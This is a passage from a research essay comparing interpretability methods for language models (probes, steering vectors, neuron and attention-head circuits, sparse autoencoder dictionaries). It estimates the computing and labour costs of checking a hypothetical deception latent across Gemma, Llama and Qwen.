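| Steering vector | Adding a direction changes the output | A clean separation between the concept and whatever accompanies it in the examples; how the model computed it |
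| Circuit of heads and neurons | Which of the model's own parts affect an answer | Units that people can easily read |

Researchers choose the concepts for probes and steering vectors themselves, so they don't depend on what a dictionary contains. However, they can find only what they look for. For example, a dictionary latent revealed that question marks were a flaw in the data of Smith and colleagues, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for them.

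A steering vector can also fail when researchers move it to another model. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2 to make the models answer in another language. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones.

Neurons are the model's own parts, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error and doesn't vary with a dictionary's random seed. But GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers, and nearly all have some effect on any given token, while Goodfire's transcoder for the same model had about 79 latents active at a time. The 2023 study of the greater-than task succeeded with neurons partly because many of them had a simple role in that task. For most tasks, researchers would have to discard thousands of small effects and then explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

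Attention heads are fewer than dictionary features and easier to test. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the indirect object study on GPT-2 small. The three name mover heads again did the most to support the right answer, but the reported effect of the S-inhibition heads appeared for only two of the three. The team confirmed one part of the original account and questioned another without using any laboratory's dictionary.

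All these methods still need access to activations, so they do nothing about the dependence on open weights.

### Checking a claim on other models and dictionaries

Researchers who continue to use released dictionaries can check their results on others. Suppose a group finds a latent for deception in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents. It could train two more dictionaries for that layer with new seeds, then look for a similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B and in a Qwen model of about the same size. At the earlier speeds and prices, with 8 billion tokens for each dictionary, the computing would cost:

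| Check | Hours on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two more dictionaries for Gemma, trained on the same activations | 52 + 2 × 32 = 116 | $290 |
| One dictionary for Llama | 44 + 36 = 80 | $200 |
| One dictionary for Qwen | About 80 | $200 |
| Total | 276 | $690 |

The total is eleven or twelve days on one processor. The group could save $400 by downloading Llama Scope, along with Qwen-Scope if it covers the chosen model.

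Labour would cost more than computing. If the checks took a junior researcher three weeks at $1,500 a week, the total would be about $5,200, of which computing is 13%. Shared software reduces the work somewhat. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues build on nnterp, a library that gives corresponding parts of different model families the same names, so researchers can reuse more of their code.

The two extra Gemma dictionaries are the best value. Under the invented error rates used earlier, if three reports using separate dictionaries agreed on a claim, the probability that it is true would rise from 50% to 96%. With a shared dictionary, that probability could not exceed 80%, however many reports agreed. The real gain would be smaller, partly because the same people would interpret all three dictionaries. Using a different SAE design for one of them would make the errors more independent.

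The comparison with Llama and Qwen tests whether the finding holds beyond Gemma. A dictionary may have missed the concept, so the group should also compute the difference in average activations between deceptive and honest texts for each of the three models, and test whether adding it to the model's activations changes behaviour in the same way across all three. This takes little computing and doesn't depend on any dictionary.

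A claim about a whole circuit costs more to check. Training a second set of residual-stream SAEs for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about 1,450 hours, or about $3,600. The method of Ghilardi and colleagues would roughly halve that if it worked as well on Gemma as on Pythia.

Few researchers will do this extra work if journals and conferences don't reward it. Michaelov and colleagues know of only one venue with a policy on closed language models, ACL Rolling Review, which tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Venues could also ask authors who report a latent from one released dictionary whether they looked for it in another.
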